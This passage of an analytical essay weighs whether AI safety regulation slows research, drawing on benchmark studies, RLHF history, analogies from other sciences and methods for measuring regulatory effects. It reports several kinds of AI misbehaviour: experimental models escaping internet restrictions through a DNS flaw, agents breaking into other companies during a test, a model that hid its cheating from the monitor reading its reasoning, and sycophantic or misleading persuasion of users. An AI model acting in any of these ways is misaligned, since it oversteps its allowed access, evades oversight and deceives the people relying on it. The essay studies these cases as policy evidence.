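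This is clearly better than leaving most of the activity unwatched, but its value depends on how much harm it prevents. A month after OpenAI announced the new controls, it paused training again. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had got round the internet restrictions through a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then resumed its most advanced training without internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Either the August safeguards were inadequate or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

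It is hard to say whether AI systems have become safer overall. Companies and evaluators reported many more incidents in 2026 than before, but they were also looking harder, and the models were more capable. A fair measure would be the number of violations per million hours of agent activity under equally careful monitoring, and no company seems to have published that figure.

The delay of another OpenAI model shows why a more capable model is not always safer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is what customers want from an agent, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when a web page fails to load may also try to get past a login page that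 blocks it.

OpenAI now argues that companies should document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the goal as a structured argument from evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear power require. The company admits that it cannot yet make its arguments about AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

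### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers often judge a model's safety by its scores on safety benchmarks. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many of these scores mostly reflect how capable the model is. They tested dozens of language models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark.

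An invented example with five models shows the calculation.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

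- Test A: the squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.
- Test B: the squares add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1.

A company could improve its score on some safety tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues found that scores on several well-known safety benchmarks, including one on common misconceptions and one on moral judgement, correlated highly with a model's general capability. The correlation was low for some tests of bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more. The team recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

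The study is a useful warning that companies may present ordinary progress as safety progress. But a property that tracks capability can still make a system safer. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is less dangerous, whatever the cause. The study also does not show that safety research raised capability, since larger models and more data could have improved both safety and capability scores.

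Later work has found that safety and capability sometimes improve together and sometimes conflict. In 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that giving reasoning models more time to think made many attacks on them less successful, even without special training. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them reason less well, and called this loss a "safety tax". Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model not to write down plans to cheat, and found that under strong training pressure it kept cheating but its written reasoning no longer revealed this. They advised companies to accept somewhat weaker models in exchange for reasoning that people can monitor.

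### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest case of safety research making AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time.

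The model that learns to predict people's choices gives each clip or answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a person will prefer A to B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives it a 73 percent chance. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions match the choices people made. When they train the main model on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model may find strange answers that score well but no person would like.

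Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to the language model GPT-3 in a 2022 paper. Their testers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version on human feedback, including an earlier stage of imitation, took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The method also made the models somewhat safer. On tasks that supplied the facts, they invented information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, they produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers, but they were no less biased on standard tests. Human feedback has since caused problems, because people reward what pleases or convinces them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way got better at persuading people that wrong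 answers were right, without getting better at the tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much.

An experiment by Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, supports Christiano's view that imitation alone would have worked almost as well for ChatGPT. They trained a language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In 65 percent of comparisons, people liked its answers at least as much as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But Meta's underlying model was newer, which may account for some of the experiment's success, and by then researchers already knew what a good chatbot looked like.

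RLHF therefore probably made chatbots useful earlier, though how much earlier is uncertain and the difference may be small. It accounts for less of the recent acceleration, because reasoning models learn mostly from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and less from human preferences. Safety researchers may still have contributed indirectly by giving the labs early practice in reinforcement learning on language models.

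### Would the labs have arisen anyway?

Fear of AI also contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic and helped DeepMind raise money. Without these companies, others would still have had most of what they needed to build systems like ChatGPT. In 2017, Google researchers who were trying to improve translation, not safety, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT. LaMDA was trained on people's ratings of its answers, but without reinforcement learning.

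The timing is harder to settle. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, so large companies were already scaling up before GPT-3. Three months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was ten times as large. Within another 15 months Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel had announced models of roughly GPT-3's size. OpenAI's lead may have been longer than that, because these companies had seen GPT-3 work before they spent the money and might have waited much longer without that example.

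Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI but chose not to, partly because it worried about its reputation. Without OpenAI, research might therefore have been similar, but products, and with them investment, might have come later. These dates suggest that worried founders brought large language models and chatbots forward by perhaps one to three years, and that someone else would have built them eventually. That estimate is little better than a guess, but even one year is far longer than the 25 days OpenAI paused in 2026.

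## Which lessons from other sciences carry over to AI?

AI's record covers only a few years, so anyone predicting the effect of a new safety rule has to rely on evidence from other fields. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful throughout the economy. Hatz answers that even a failed analogy can be useful, because we learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Comparisons with pathogens, stem cells and scanners can be useful in the same way, but a result from any of these fields carries over only if AI shares the conditions that produced it.

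### Who pays and where the work can go

The American pauses on gain-of-function research worked mainly through grants, which frontier labs hardly need. But private investors can also withdraw quickly. They left gene therapy after its early failures, and the loss of funding lasted far longer than the regulators' halt. The break-ins of July 2026 did not drive away AI's investors, but nobody died in them. After a deadly accident, frontier labs might lose more research to investors withdrawing than to any new law.

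American stem cell scientists began to make up for lost federal money within about three years, and some European crop companies moved to America. AI research can probably move at least as easily. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that Chinese labs can build models nearly as good as the leading ones at a fraction of American computing costs, with weaker safeguards. If one country banned a kind of AI training, some of it would probably continue elsewhere, perhaps less safely.

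Most new AI laws, however, apply wherever a company sells its models. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state. A lab that moved to Texas would still have to comply to keep its customers in California. These laws are therefore more likely to delay products than to drive researchers out of the state.

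Such delays have already happened in Europe. The research organisation GovAI, in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of the delays.

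There is little good evidence on whether European rules drive AI talent away. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares where inventors lived with where the owners of their AI patents were based. From 2018 to 2022, European owners applied for 22 to 47 more patents a year on American inventions than American owners did on European ones. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that talent flows towards Europe. But an engineer who moves from Paris to San Francisco and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so the figures leave out the moves that worry European politicians.

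### Who bears the harm

The chemists at the University of California were most at risk from a fire themselves, so they had a reason to be careful even without inspectors. In dangerous virus research, the public shares the risk. AI is closer to virus research, because a released model can harm people who never chose to use it, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test.

A lab that pays for only part of the damage it causes will tend to do too little safety work, even if it judges the danger correctly. A binding rule could therefore prevent more harm in AI than in chemistry. It may also reduce output more, because labs would have to do work that benefits them little.

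### Whether the rule is clear

Stem cell scientists reported more harm from a long legal dispute than from a brief halt in funding, and Biogen chose a city with strict but settled rules. AI companies seem to react similarly to legal uncertainty. GovAI found that delays in Europe became rarer, possibly because regulators had explained how data protection law applied to language models, though the companies had also gained experience.

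The AI Act shows how hard it is to write clear rules in advance. The EU postponed its requirements for many high-risk systems by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards were late, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay spares companies from guessing how to comply, but it prolongs the uncertainty, which is hardest on small firms without lawyers.

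Supervised trials may help. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2015, where selected firms test new products under supervision. Their funding rose by 15 percent, and they became 50 percent more likely to raise capital. But the regulator chose the firms, so they may have been more promising from the start. A sandbox also makes compliance easier, so its success is weak evidence about the burden of ordinary rules.

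### What buyers want

Hospitals bought scanners that used less radiation, and manufacturers responded with more inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to put similar pressure on AI developers. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

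Market pressure will probably reduce everyday errors much more than rare, severe ones. It could plausibly reduce failures that show up early and often, but a model that behaves well in tests and badly later would seem safe to a buyer. Customers also value persistence, the trait that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some safety work makes the product stronger, as training on human feedback did. Demands for such work should not slow research and may speed it up. Monitoring, however, may slow research because it uses computing power that could have gone to experiments.

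A safer product is not always a safer outcome. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which safety investment can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Suppose that a safeguard halves the chance of a serious failure in each place where a system is used, and that customers then use it in three times as many places. The expected number of failures is

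0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was before.

### How fast the field moves

A two-month ethics review adds about 3 percent to the length of a five-year clinical trial. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days between models. If a lab finishes a new model every six months, a 75-day wait takes up about 40 percent of that time. The loss would be smaller in practice, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

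Slow review can also fail to protect anyone. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but didn't get access to Anthropic's Mythos until five months after it was announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Five months is long enough for attackers to use a model's abilities, or for a newer model to replace it.

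The NIH could loosen its rules on recombinant DNA after about two years because they were guidelines, which are quicker to change than statutes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure duties should stay useful longer than technical requirements and hold back less research, but they do not stop a company from openly taking a large risk.

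### Universities and frontier labs

The same rule can have opposite effects on a frontier lab and a university group. The table lists the effects we would expect if the patterns from other fields also hold in AI.

| Rule | Frontier lab | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions on public grants | Hardly any effect | Delays, and some abandoned projects |
| Annual audits of large developers | A cost it can afford | No direct effect |
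| Liability for altered copies of open models | Fewer open releases, but little change to internal research | Loss of models it studies |
| A cap on computing power for training | Slower work on its largest models | Little effect, since its models are far smaller |
| Compulsory disclosure of safety tests | Extra paperwork | New material to study |

The state laws mostly don't cover academics. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more computing than almost any university could afford, and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York also exempts accredited universities that do academic research, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

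The EU's AI Act draws the line differently, exempting research, testing and development until a model reaches the market or goes into service, according to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that such testing is often hard to distinguish from laboratory work. A university team testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital may therefore face the Act's requirements, while a frontier lab may be exempt during a training run from which its agents could escape.

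### Famous scandals and unprecedented harms

One objection to all these comparisons is that many of the cases are famous because of a scandal. Scandals tend to happen where safety is poor and easy improvements remain, as at UCLA, so the rules that follow may look less burdensome than they would be elsewhere. Scandals also provoke unusually strong reactions, as in coal mining, which can make safety look more burdensome. It is impossible to tell which bias is larger. Researchers also have little reason to study a rule that caused no trouble.

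Some of the best evidence comes from measures that were not prompted by an accident or scandal. California's randomly assigned inspections caused no detectable loss of jobs or sales, while Bush's limit on stem cell funding probably set American research back for several years. Results differ widely, then, even without a scandal. For AI, the cases that began with a death are probably a better guide to what would follow a disaster than to the effects of state laws passed before one.

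Another objection is that AI's possible harms are too large or too uncertain for past cases to help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events like the car accidents insurers use to set prices. Without one, they say, estimates of the chance of catastrophe are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

This is a good reason not to apply virology's probability of disaster to AI, but a much weaker reason to ignore what other fields show about how researchers behave. A doctoral student who fears losing a grant will probably act much the same in AI as in virology. These lessons will weaken as AI does more of the research, because safety requirements such as forms and training take up scientists' time, whereas in a lab run largely by AI agents they would mainly use up computing power.

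Even an enormous danger does not guarantee agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic technology under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. China may well see an agreement to slow AI the same way if it would preserve an American lead.

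### Weighing lost research against catastrophe

A rule that reduces research can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Let V be the yearly value of AI research, c the fraction lost to the rule, D the damage from a catastrophe, and Δp the amount by which the rule lowers its yearly probability. The rule is worthwhile if

Δp × D > c × V.

Suppose that the research is worth $1 trillion a year and the rule costs 5 percent of it, or $50 billion. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and each life is worth $1 million, then D is $8,000 trillion. The rule breaks even if

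Δp = $50 billion ÷ $8,000 trillion = 0.00000625, or 1 in 160,000 per year.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent over a century, or about 1 in 2,000 per year, would support the rule if it removed just over 1 percent of that risk. At Ng's estimate of one in 10 million per century, removing the whole risk would be worth only $8 million a year.

This argument does not justify every restriction. The value of research includes the lives that earlier medical discoveries would save, so V may be much larger. A useless rule has a Δp of zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely. No one could detect a fall of 1 in 160,000 by counting catastrophes, so studies would have to count warning signs, such as agents escaping from tests.

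### Rules that begin at different dates

Better evidence could come from the new laws, which take effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law on frontier models |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement of its duties for general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law, and Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules |
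| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for many high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's safety framework and audit duties |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates and describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states anyway. This coverage makes it hard to find a frontier lab for the comparison group.

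Release dates avoid this problem, because a company can launch the same model on different days in different places. Economists could extend GovAI's list past August 2026 and compare delays in the EU with delays in Britain, which has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If the share of delayed models rose from 2 to 8 percent in the EU and from 1 to 3 percent in Britain, the estimated effect would be

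(8 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 4 percentage points.

Stricter European enforcement of data protection law could produce the same result. American export controls and releases limited to selected customers would also complicate the comparison. The starting date is imprecise because companies may prepare early or comply late. When enforcement began, 20 of the required summaries of training data were still missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

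The rules on high-risk uses should allow a better test on smaller companies. Researchers could compare start-ups, patents and new products in hiring software, which the rules cover, with those in similar software that they don't. Existing patent evidence is too early to help. Tomić and Dragičević found that AI patents grew by 98 percent in the EU and 79 percent in the United States between 2016–2020 and 2021. But the Commission proposed the Act only in 2021, and the EU was also planning large chip subsidies at the time.

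### Developers near a legal threshold

Developers just above and just below a threshold should be similar, except that the rule applies to only one group. Researchers could combine Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with company accounts, then compare how often each group releases models, how long it tests them and how many incidents it reports.

Models on either side of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations are hard to compare because developers choose how much computing power to use. If many models stopped just short of the threshold, that would be good evidence that the law had redirected research, but the models on either side would no longer be comparable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the threshold may matter less as capabilities come from sources other than pre-training.

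Companies are less likely to hold down their revenue, but few will have revenue near $500 million at any one time. A company whose revenue triples every year grows from $450 million to $550 million in about two months. Such rapid growth would also change its research.

A finding that state AI laws had no effect would be easy to misread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law mostly mirror existing industry practice, while the strictest ones failed. Companies may also delay compliance if they expect Congress to override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal.

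### One lab's pause against its rivals

To study OpenAI's September pause, researchers could build a "synthetic" OpenAI, a weighted average of rival labs whose benchmark scores matched OpenAI's over time before the pause. Any later gap between the two would be the estimated effect of the pause. Researchers would then repeat the calculation for each rival, as if it had paused, to see how often such a gap arises by chance.

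With only four rivals for comparison, a lab would have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest gap at random. Meeting the usual 5 percent standard would take at least 19 rivals, and there are not that many frontier labs. The year's incidents had also affected some of the rivals, and benchmark scores could take months to show an effect, by which time other events would have influenced them too.

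A lab could learn more by randomly choosing half of a set of comparable research projects to get a stricter safety review now, with the rest getting it three months later. It could then compare the two groups' experiments finished, computing power used and violations per hour of agent activity. Projects too dangerous to run without the review would have to stay out of the trial. Staff might also move between the groups or copy the stricter practices, which would make both the review's safety benefit and its burden on research look smaller than they were.
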